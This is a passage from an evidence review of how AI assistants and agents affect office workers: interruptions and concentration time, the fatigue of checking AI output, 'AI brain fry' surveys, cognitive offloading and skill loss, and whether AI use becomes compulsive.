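Regular users gained concentration time partly because they handled their email in fewer sessions, not just because they spent less time on it. If the 3.6 hours they saved on email include the 50 minutes saved outside working hours, their email time during working hours fell by about 2.7 hours, yet their concentration time rose by 4. Suppose someone checks her email four times in two hours, for five minutes each time, with 20 minutes before and after each check. She has no 30-minute stretch without email, so she has no concentration time by this measure. If she does all 20 minutes of email at the start, she has 100 minutes of concentration time.

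Concentration time can still include chats and meetings, but meeting time did not change, so people did not simply fill the extra stretches with video calls. The researchers could not see the content of people's work, so they could not tell how people did use that time.

With AI, workers completed documents they wrote with colleagues three days faster, a 25% reduction from an average of 12 days. Documents they wrote alone took about as long as before. These times run from a document's creation to its completion, so they include days when nobody worked on it.

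Workers saved about the same amount of email time whether more or fewer of their close coworkers had Copilot. Dillon and colleagues found that regular users with more such coworkers spent 3.7 fewer hours on email, compared with 3.4 fewer for those with fewer such coworkers. If easier writing had led coworkers to send much more email, the first group should have saved less time. But even in that group, only 37% of close coworkers had Copilot on average, so the trial could not test an office where everyone has it.

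AI tools have changed considerably since the trial ended in October 2024. Copilot mainly summarised, searched and drafted when a worker asked it to, while an agent can work unattended and then interrupt her with a question or a result. Copilot was also built into programs that people already used, and ActivTrak's October data showed the least switching with that arrangement. The trial is therefore good evidence that an AI tool can reduce fragmentation, but it is little guide to how fragmented work becomes for someone who supervises three agents in separate windows.

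### Limiting and batching agents' messages

An agent could avoid some interruptions by asking fewer questions or by holding its messages until a suitable time. In a 2004 experiment, Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey used models of a task to predict when a person's mental load would be low, and found that the timing of an interruption affected how people felt about it.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests "interruption budgets", which limit how much of a user's attention an agent may take up during a task. A user can approve a small change in seconds but may need ten minutes to explain a missing requirement, so the researchers count questions and also weight interruptions by how much attention they demand. They compare agents that ask equally many questions or demand equal attention, and have people judge the burden. This can show which agent makes better use of a limited budget, but not whether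 that agent gives a worker longer stretches of concentration on her other tasks.

The best direct test of batching is a two-week field experiment on smartphone notifications with 237 people, published in 2019. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to receive their notifications in three batches a day. This group felt more attentive and productive and less stressed than people who received notifications as usual. Participants who received no notifications gained few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. The results were self-reported, and phone messages rarely hold up other work, whereas an AI agent's question can.

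Responding to agents in batches leaves them idle for longer. Suppose a worker starts three agents at once and they finish after 20, 35 and 45 minutes. If she responds to each immediately and needs five minutes to get into her own task each time, she has 30 usable minutes out of the first 50, and no stretch longer than 15. If she ignores all three until the 50 minutes are up, she gets 45 minutes in a row, which is enough for a problem that wouldn't fit into the shorter stretches, but the agents are idle for a combined 50 minutes. That matters little if they have produced drafts that nobody needs until the afternoon. It matters more if one of them stopped after 20 minutes because it needed an answer she could have given in a few seconds.

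## Checking AI output and mental fatigue

When a worker leaves an agent running and comes back to answer its questions, her job is to specify what she wants, watch the work and judge the result, rather than do the task herself. The time-saved formula includes the minutes she spends on this but not how tiring they are. Ten minutes spent looking for a mistake in an AI tool's analysis may tire her more than ten minutes spent typing up her own.

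### From producing work to supervising it

The best evidence on this change comes from software development. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports two surveys of professional engineers, one in October 2024 and one in April 2025, with 95 people answering both. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and only 2% said they spent more. Of six tasks, only reviewing code took more time on average, and the increase was slight. Between the two surveys, the balance shifted further from designing, writing and restructuring code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it.

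Vella and Blincoe call the new part of the job "supervisory engineering work", which means directing an AI tool, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. Some of this work, such as rewriting an instruction for the third time, is neither writing code nor reviewing it. One developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) had moved from carrying out every step to "orchestrating work streams and evaluating outcomes". Another expected to spend more time refining the criteria for finished work than refining the work. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, the 48 programmers surveyed by Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) reported breaking problems into parts less often and switching tasks more when they used AI.

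Supervising a task can require as much expertise as doing it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), someone who approves an agent's actions has to judge each step as an expert would, anticipate unintended effects, follow the plan and remember what the agent has already done. A person doing the task herself already knows most of this because she made the earlier decisions, but a supervisor has to reconstruct it. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), Alami, Paja and Tiwari interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began adopting AI. Checking was a strain for the interviewees partly because they were still accountable for code they had not written, and had to understand it well enough to answer for it.

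More supervision does not necessarily make a job harder overall. Vella and Blincoe asked how AI affected the mental effort of development, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). Among people who answered both surveys, the average fell from 3.74 to 3.60, which is still above the midpoint, and the drop could be due to chance. Many developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found supervising agents mentally demanding, even though most reported a lighter workload. They may be doing less work in total while doing more of the work that tires them.

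### Why checking can be tiring

Workers make more decisions per hour when they have to check AI output. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) describes an increase in "decision density", meaning that developers make more small decisions per task because they have to compare and prune the AI's suggestions. The article draws on only eight sources, seven of them blogs and other posts by practitioners, so it is more useful for explaining the idea than for showing how common the problem is.

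Decisions per hour can rise even if each task needs fewer of them. Suppose an analyst takes an hour to write a memo and makes 12 decisions in the process. With AI, she finishes a memo in 20 minutes and makes 8 decisions about the draft. If she produces three memos an hour, she makes 24 decisions instead of 12. She also loses the minutes of typing and formatting that used to separate her decisions.

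Psychologists disagree about how quickly such effort wears people down. One popular theory holds that every act of self-control uses up a limited mental resource, and some researchers have extended it to decisions. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested the theory on more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect, but the tasks lasted only minutes. In 2022, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues gave people either hard or easy versions of the same mental tasks for more than six hours and found a clearer effect. Those given the hard versions became more inclined to choose small, quick rewards over larger, later ones. A full day of demanding work therefore seems to affect people in a way that a few minutes of it may not.

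Checking also requires sustained attention to catch rare errors. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Joel Warm and colleagues concluded in a 2008 review that such monitoring is stressful and takes hard mental work, even though it looks easy.

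Rare errors are easier to miss even without fatigue. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for particular objects. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same rates applied to AI drafts, a person checking 1,000 drafts would miss 35 errors when 500 drafts contained one, and 3 when only 10 did. With more accurate AI tools, fewer errors would get through, but the checker would have to read 990 sound drafts to catch 7 bad ones.

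The review *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the resulting strain "verification fatigue" and warns that detailed explanations from an AI tool can make it worse by adding more to read. Some people respond by checking selectively. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely.

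*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) measured mental workload directly in a small experiment. Twenty students read six short programs, three of them with help from Google's Gemini chatbot, and then answered questions about each program without AI. Every few seconds a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button. Slower reactions suggest that the main task leaves less spare attention. Reactions were 12.7% slower when students read with AI than without it, and 6.9% slower during the questions that followed. Scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

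The students' own ratings of their workload showed no clear difference. People may therefore overlook some of the effort of using AI, which could help explain why most frequent users tell Gallup that their mental effort has not changed. But with only 20 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. The slower reactions during the questions may also have another explanation, because about a quarter of the students had let the chatbot's explanations replace reading the code and may have had to read it properly for the first time while answering. The experiment measured workload over a few minutes, so it does not show how tired someone would be after a day of such work.

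### The 6.4 hours a week spent making AI usable

The Work AI Institute's survey, described by Hinds and colleagues, gives the most detailed estimate of how much supervision AI requires. In December 2025 and January 2026, the institute surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who mostly use computers, half of them in the United States and a quarter each in the United Kingdom and Australia. AI users spent 6.4 hours a week on what the institute calls "botsitting": 2.3 hours supplying context, 2.2 hours reviewing outputs, 1.7 hours fixing problems and 0.2 hours on other work such as moving results between tools. Fixing problems was the most exhausting of these tasks.

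The 6.4 hours made up 37% of the time workers said they spent on AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. That is far more than in ActivTrak's records, where most AI users spend less than 24 minutes a week in AI tools. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards technology companies and AI users, and people do some of the checking outside the AI tool. These differences may explain some of the gap, but it is so large that many respondents probably overestimated their hours.

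Some of this supervision, such as checking the figures in an important forecast, is part of doing the work well, while some, such as pasting the same background into a third AI tool, adds nothing. Workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time supervising it, compared with 33% for those who reported the weakest results. They were also more likely to have caught and fixed an AI error in the previous month (79% compared with 64%). These results are self-reported, and the comparison cannot show that supervision improved them. People who get good results may also give AI harder tasks, which need more checking.

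People who felt worn out by AI also spent more of their AI time on supervision, at 43% compared with 34% for everyone else. An employer who discouraged checking might therefore reduce fatigue but also lower quality. Reducing the amount of context workers have to supply looks safer. Among workers who could get the information they needed through their AI tools, 18% felt worn out by AI, compared with 50% of those who could not. However, Glean runs the institute and sells workplace AI that draws on a company's own information, so this finding also supports its product. Companies that organise their information well may also be less exhausting places to work for other reasons.

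### Boston Consulting Group's study of "AI brain fry"

In March 2026, researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, published a study in Harvard Business Review of what they call "AI brain fry". BCG advises companies on adopting AI. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) reports that the study covered 1,488 American workers at large companies. Search Engine Journal dates the survey to January.

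Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents who used AI said yes when asked if they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches. One finance director had gone back and forth with AI for so long that the result no longer made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

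The 14% is the share of AI users who had ever felt this way, whether for one afternoon or every day. Respondents also had to identify AI as the cause, which is difficult if they were using it to meet a tight deadline.

Rates varied by job. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources, 18% in software development and about 9% in management. Julie Bedard, one of the researchers, suggested that marketing's rate is higher because quality there is more subjective, according to The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*. A programmer can often test whether code works, but a marketer choosing between slogans has no similar way to know when to stop.

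Axios reports that people who used several AI tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk of mental fatigue. Self-reported productivity rose with a second tool and more slowly with a third, then fell among people who used four or more. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, wrote that it "plummeted", but the original article, quoted in Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry*, says only that scores "dipped". Extra switching between tools could contribute to both the fatigue and the drop in productivity scores.

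The kind of AI use also mattered. The table combines figures from Rogelberg, Big Medium and UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026), which includes an interview with the study's co-author Gabriella Kellerman.

| Groups compared | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI work that needs more oversight, and work that needs less | Mental effort | 14% higher |
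| | Mental fatigue | 12% higher |
| | Information overload | 19% higher |
| People with and without brain fry | Decision fatigue | 33% higher |
| | Minor errors | 11% higher |
| | Major errors | 39% higher |
| | Intention to quit | 34%, compared with 25% |
| People who use AI for routine tasks, and people who do not | Burnout | 15% lower |

These correlations come from a single survey, so they cannot show that AI caused the fatigue or that the fatigue caused the errors. Having too much work may lead an employee to use more AI tools, feel exhausted, make mistakes and want to leave. People in a bad mood may also rate everything about their job more harshly. Workers whose managers answered their questions about AI reported 15% less mental fatigue, but a helpful manager probably makes any job less tiring.

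The affected group is also small. Even if everyone in the sample used AI, 14% would be about 208 people. With a group that size, the measured nine-point gap in intention to quit could plausibly reflect a true gap of anywhere from about 2 to 16 points.

The CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI Use Avoiding Brain Fry and Reducing Burnout* notes that people who used AI for routine tasks had lower burnout but not lower mental fatigue. Kellerman told UNLEASH that burnout is emotional and physical exhaustion, while brain fry is an overload of attention and decision-making, and that people with one did not generally have the other. Handing over tedious work may therefore make people happier in their jobs without reducing their mental fatigue.

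### Whether routine work gives the mind a rest

An ordinary office day mixes hard problems with easy tasks such as expense forms, formatting and filing. If the easy tasks let people recover, a day without them could be more tiring even if it isn't longer. Suppose a lawyer does four hours of demanding work and four of routine work, and AI cuts the routine work to one hour. If her firm fills the three free hours with more contracts to review, her demanding work rises to seven hours. If she takes breaks or goes home early instead, it stays at four. Losing routine work is therefore a problem mainly when harder work replaces it.

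In 2006, Kimberly Elsbach and Andrew Hargadon similarly proposed that overworked professionals should alternate demanding work with "mindless" work, which is easy and carries little pressure to perform, so that they have the mental capacity to be creative. They presented this as a theory of how to arrange a working day and did not test it.

Some evidence supports it. In a study published in 2014, Gloria Mark and her colleagues followed 32 office workers for five days and repeatedly asked them how they felt. The workers were happiest during routine work and most stressed during focused work. In a 2009 review of 117 studies, Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod found that setting a problem aside for a while generally helps people solve it, but less so if they fill the time with demanding tasks. For word puzzles, doing an easy task in between helped more than doing nothing.

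Ordinary breaks may work just as well for recovery. In a 2022 review, Patricia Albulescu and colleagues found that breaks of up to ten minutes made people feel more energetic and less tired, but did not clearly improve performance overall. People may need longer breaks after very demanding tasks. If breaks are enough, a worker who loses her filing to AI needs only permission to take them, though filing may be easier to justify to a manager than a break.

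Monotonous work is not always restful. A worker can let her mind wander with little risk while filing receipts, but if she does so while checking AI drafts for rare errors, she may miss them. If AI replaces filing with checking, her day may be just as repetitive but less restful.

Many people are glad to be rid of tedious work. Engineers told Vella and Blincoe that they were spending less time on repetitive code. Mali and colleagues cite two surveys. In one, 481 programmers most wanted to hand over the activities they enjoyed least, such as writing tests. In the other, which covered more than 2,000 developers, repetitive tasks were among the ten most common causes of unhappiness. Alami and colleagues cite a field study in which developers valued AI for monotonous tasks and felt that it improved their workload.

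This relief is consistent with the finding that people are happiest during routine work. Formatting can be pleasant for ten minutes after a difficult meeting, but it is dull for a whole afternoon. A worker may therefore benefit from keeping a little routine work and handing the rest to AI, particularly if she can choose when to do it. But in the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 51% of workers said AI had also automated meaningful work that they would have preferred to keep.

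## Whether people think less about work they do with AI

Workers who hand meaningful tasks to AI may also stop thinking about them. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a mental task to an outside aid, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. With AI tools, people can offload writing, analysis and judgement as well as memory and arithmetic. They can spend the effort they save on harder questions, or they can think less.

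### How to tell moved effort from lost effort

Suppose an analyst spends an hour on a market report, 40 minutes collecting figures and 20 interpreting them. An AI tool cuts the collecting to 10 minutes. If she now spends 50 minutes interpreting the figures, her effort has moved to the harder part of the work. If she still spends 20 and stops after half an hour, her total effort has fallen. In both cases she could truthfully say in a survey that AI had made it easier to collect information.

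She might also use the free half hour to write a second report. Each report still gets 20 minutes of interpretation, but she now spends 40 minutes of the hour interpreting instead of 20. A study of single reports would miss this increase.

To separate these cases, researchers would have to measure effort on each part of a task, and on whatever the worker does next, with and without AI. They would also have to test the quality of the thinking, for example by planting errors in a draft, because a person can look at a page for 20 minutes without thinking hard about it. To learn whether offloading weakens a skill, they would need to test people later without AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of AI use show tasks and outputs, but not whether users get better at doing the tasks alone. Fan proposes linking such records to independent tests,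 while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

### What knowledge workers report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at work at least once a week. Respondents described 936 tasks they had done with AI. For each, they said whether they had thought critically and how AI had changed the effort required for six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. Most understood critical thinking as making sure the work was good enough, by setting goals, refining prompts and checking the output.

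They reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence that the AI tool would do the task well, on a five-point scale, halved the odds of critical thinking, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. An extra point of confidence in their own ability would raise the chance from 60% to about 66%.

AI usually made the mental activities feel easier. Respondents reported less effort in 79% of examples for understanding and organising information, but in only 55% for evaluating it. They reported more effort in 16% of examples for evaluation, compared with 4% for recalling facts. In their written answers, people described shifting from searching for information to verifying it, and from solving problems to adapting the AI's answer to their situation. These shifts resemble the move towards supervision in software development.

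The survey recorded perceived effort, which could fall for several reasons. Lee and colleagues note that people may think as much as before but feel supported, may leave the thinking to the AI, or may think less overall. Respondents may also confuse an easier task with easier critical thinking. The experiment by White and colleagues suggests that people's own ratings can leave out some of their effort.

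The link between trust and critical thinking also has innocent explanations. People may trust AI most on simple tasks that need little thought. One respondent asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional and saw no reason to think critically about it. People who check carefully may also find more errors and therefore trust the tool less. More worryingly, 44 respondents said they lacked time to think critically, including a salesperson who could lose their job for missing a daily quota. Another 58 had trouble judging the output, for instance because they did not know the subject.

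### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people had understood instead of asking how hard they had worked. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on explaining the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

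The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen through a fellowship. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points instead of 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from fixing them on their own.

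The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. But four of the 26 people without AI had not finished the second task when time ran out, while everyone with AI had, so the time limit may have made the measured time savings smaller than the real ones.

Screen recordings showed that people used the chatbot in very different ways:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
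|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

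The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, as much as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than having the chatbot write everything, so learning added little time in this experiment. On a larger task, handing over all the code would probably save much more time.

The table does not prove that asking questions preserves learning, because people chose how to use the chatbot. The programmers who asked about concepts may have been more able or more curious people who would have done well anyway. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some participants to ask only conceptual questions.

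The quiz shows that the AI group learned less about Trio, not that they lost any skill they already had. A programmer who needs the library once may not mind learning less about it, but she is worse off if she later has to approve code that an AI agent writes with it.

The gap can persist after the session ends. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 55 students, in which one task took an average of 5.9 minutes with AI and 11.4 without. Students without AI scored higher on a retention quiz, both immediately and 48 hours later. By then, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. However, people naturally remember less of what they did not write, and they can understand a program without remembering its exact wording.

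### What "Your Brain on ChatGPT" measured

In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and her colleagues released *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, an experiment that received wide press coverage. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. After three sessions, 18 returned for a fourth, in which the people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with ChatGPT. In the first three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that signals from different parts of the scalp were less closely related. They were also worst at quoting from their own essays. The researchers called the harm from relying on AI "cognitive debt".

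Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a reliable version would need about 159 participants. They also criticised the original team for running up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how it corrected for chance findings. In the original experiment, people who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who wrote unaided, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any outside help builds up a cognitive debt.

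Weaker connectivity during writing does not show lasting harm, because brain activity depends on what a person is doing at the time. Stanković and colleagues point out that it may also reflect a different strategy, shifting attention or lower motivation. To demonstrate lasting harm, researchers would have to give people the same unaided task before and after months of AI use, and compare them with people who had not used AI.

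The fourth session came closest to such a test. People who had previously used ChatGPT still showed weaker connectivity when they wrote without it. But very few people took part, and the ChatGPT users had missed three sessions of practice at writing unaided. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to describe the results with words such as "dumb", "harm" or "brain damage".

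### When people accept wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer as one's own judgement with little scrutiny. This differs from offloading a calculation, where the worker still decides what to calculate and how to use the result. Shaw and Nave tested for cognitive surrender in three experiments with 1,372 people, who solved reasoning puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others.

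In the first experiment, correct advice from a chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no chatbot, and wrong advice lowered it by 15 points. PsyPost reports accuracy of about 31% with wrong advice, which implies about 46% without the chatbot and 71% with correct advice. So many people who could have solved a puzzle alone got it wrong because they followed the chatbot.

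These figures also show why people may be sensible to follow a reliable tool:

*Average change in accuracy = 25 × share of answers that are right − 15 × share that are wrong*

A chatbot would raise accuracy by 5 percentage points if it were right half the time, and by 23 if it were right 95% of the time. Below 37.5%, it would lower accuracy. These figures assume that people would follow wrong answers just as often if they were rarer, but rare errors are generally easier to miss. Average accuracy is also a poor guide when one mistake does more harm than many correct answers do good, as it can in a contract or a diagnosis.

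Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong. An overconfident worker sees less reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers, while those who enjoyed thinking problems through were less likely to.

In the third experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them immediately whether each one was right. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), people then rejected wrong advice far more often, though wrong advice still reduced their accuracy. Few office jobs provide such quick feedback. An analyst who accepts a flawed forecast may not discover the error for months, and by then she may not remember how she arrived at the forecast.

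### What happens when the AI is taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on how people perform after losing access to AI. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text, some of them with a chatbot based on GPT-5 that gave them the answer on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

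| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI and without AI | Skipped, after AI and without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more people who struggled with fractions remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before providing AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping could be due to chance in that experiment, but it was clear again in the reading experiment.

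In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers. These people later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People who had access to the chatbot but did not use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that was never offered AI. Not using the chatbot is unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions, so people who chose different ways of using it probably differed in ability or motivation from the start. The initial test had only three easy problems and may not have detected these differences.

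The randomised comparison is sounder, but it does not necessarily show that AI weakened anyone's ability. People without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many in the AI group had practised on none. Some in the AI group may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed to lose the chatbot. Liu and colleagues tested people right after about ten minutes of AI use, so their results do not show whether the effect lasts to the next day or grows over months.

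Lost practice matters more for people who are still learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems, but 17% worse than the other students in a later exam without it. A GPT-4 tutor designed to support learning reduced the harm. *PAUSE* (2026) cites a longer-term analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and later did worse on supervised questions.

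People may use AI at work to do things they never learned to do. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. The study's researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants hadn't lost any skill, but their employer would be mistaken to treat them as data scientists, because they hadn't learned to do the work themselves.

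### Prompts that make people plan

If the way people use AI affects how much they think, software could steer them towards better habits. A Microsoft Research team tested this by adding planning questions to an AI writing tool. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* describes their experiment, in which 297 knowledge workers each wrote two briefs with AI, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work at a client company.

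For the first brief, the researchers randomly gave about half the participants extra panels. The panels appeared after a participant typed a request and before the AI wrote a draft. One had questions about the message the participant wanted to convey, who would read it and what the reader should take from it. Another had choices about the analysis, the structure and the critical issues to address. Everyone wrote the second brief without panels.

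| Measure | Panels for the first brief | No panels |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental load on first brief, from 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Named the first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Named the second topic three days later | 54% | 38% |

An AI judge rated the panel group's briefs slightly higher, by 0.09 points on a four-point scale for the first brief and 0.07 for the second. Human raters scored a sample of the briefs and saw a larger advantage. The panel group also set clearer goals and broke the task down better in their own prompts for the second brief, which suggests they had learned to plan rather than just filling in boxes.

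The panels added 11.5 minutes to the first brief, an increase of 70%. That is a lot of extra time for a gain of 0.09 points on one document. If the habit lasted for ten briefs, the extra time would average just over a minute per brief, but the researchers tested only one further brief, in the same session.

The memory result is weaker than it looks. Only 159 people returned for the follow-up, where they just had to name what they had written about, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. More than half of the returning participants without panels could not name their first topic after three days, but everybody used AI, so the experiment cannot show how many would have forgotten it without AI.

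Many participants put little thought into their prompts, even with a £20 bonus for the best briefs. For the second brief, 37% of the panel group and 44% of the others pasted in much of the task description. The panel group produced better work but rated the AI as less helpful. Software companies that want satisfied users may therefore hesitate to add such questions. A worker can still write down her goal and an outline before opening the tool.

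The panels mostly encouraged planning and did not make people challenge the finished draft. Other designs address that more directly. Zana Buçinca and others, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to wait before seeing it. Explaining the advice reduced that reliance less. The Microsoft team also cites a study in which students who came up with ideas before consulting AI did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without it.

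### When offloading frees effort for something else

People have offloaded mental work to tools for thousands of years, often amid similar complaints. Socrates objected to writing, the abbot Trithemius to printing, and arithmetic teachers to calculators. Yet an engineer who no longer does long division by hand can compare more designs, and few people would say she thinks less. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, likewise ask when apparent laziness is really "resource reallocation". On this view, testing workers without AI measures a skill they may no longer need, like testing an accountant on mental arithmetic.

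Several studies support part of this reply, because they show that AI help need not impair later unaided work:

- Pankiewicz and Baker (2024), in *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*, gave programming students AI hints about their errors for the first half of each module. Once the hints stopped, these students did better than a control group on five of the six most common types of error.
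- *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who had relied heavily on AI-written code later modified programs by hand as well as other beginners, and sometimes better.
- The Microsoft team cites an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort during practice but wrote better letters afterwards without AI.

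In these studies, people learned from the hints, code or examples that AI gave them, so less effort does not always mean less learning. But the studies do not show that anyone put the effort they saved into harder questions.

The comparison with calculators also has limits. People using a calculator still decide what to calculate and why, but they can hand those decisions to an AI tool too. Calculators are also reliable enough that users rarely need to check them, whereas people who rely on AI need enough skill to recognise a bad answer. If they never acquire that skill, they cannot use the effort they save to supervise the tool well.

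Experts are therefore better placed than beginners to offload work to AI. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study of students who used AI to find errors in machine learning code. Those who already understood the problem asked specific questions and did better, while the others followed the AI down unproductive paths. In other studies they cite, researchers and journalists were happy to hand over routine tasks but not analysis and decisions, which they were reluctant to give up. But even experts may need to keep practising. Shaw and Nave cite research on doctors who used AI during endoscopies and became worse at detecting problems when they worked without it. That research was observational, so something else may have contributed to the decline.

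A team can also lose understanding even when none of its members loses a skill. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that some researchers use "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. Suppose five programmers let AI write their code and use the time to improve the product's design. Each may think as hard as before, and about more important questions. But if the program fails, the team may have nobody who knows how it works.

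## Whether AI tools encourage compulsive use

Workers can protect their thinking time by planning a document before they open an AI tool, or by ignoring their AI agents for an hour, but only if they can stick to the plan. Some heavy users say they can't. Use is compulsive when it continues against the user's own intentions or despite harm. Long hours alone don't make it compulsive, since people also work late because a project is interesting or due tomorrow.

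### Why another try is tempting

A prompt takes seconds to write, and the result, which often arrives within minutes, may be useless or better than the user had hoped. *Toxic Flow* (2026), an essay about running several coding agents at once, compares the experience to playing a slot machine. Slot machines pay out after an unpredictable number of attempts, a pattern psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. In the 1950s Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner showed that animals on such a schedule respond quickly and steadily. Animals rewarded only occasionally also tend to keep trying for longer once the rewards stop, perhaps because they have already been through similar runs of failures.

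Near misses may also encourage compulsive use. In a 2009 experiment, Luke Clark and colleagues found that people disliked near misses on a simulated slot machine more than clear losses, but wanted to keep playing more after near misses if they had chosen the winning symbol themselves. AI users also have a sense of control, because they word the request, and they see many near successes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 39% of developers said their agents often produced plausible but incorrect output. However, Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues concluded in 2020, from a review and new experiments, that there is little good evidence that near misses make gamblers play longer.

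The comparison with gambling fails in several ways. A near miss on a slot machine pays nothing, while a worker can often finish a nearly correct program by hand. She can also improve her chances of a good result by describing the task better or splitting it up. Most importantly, slot machine players lose money on average, whereas 76% of the developers in the same study said agents justified their cost and 72% said agents made coding more enjoyable. People who return to a tool that works and that they like may simply be making a good choice.

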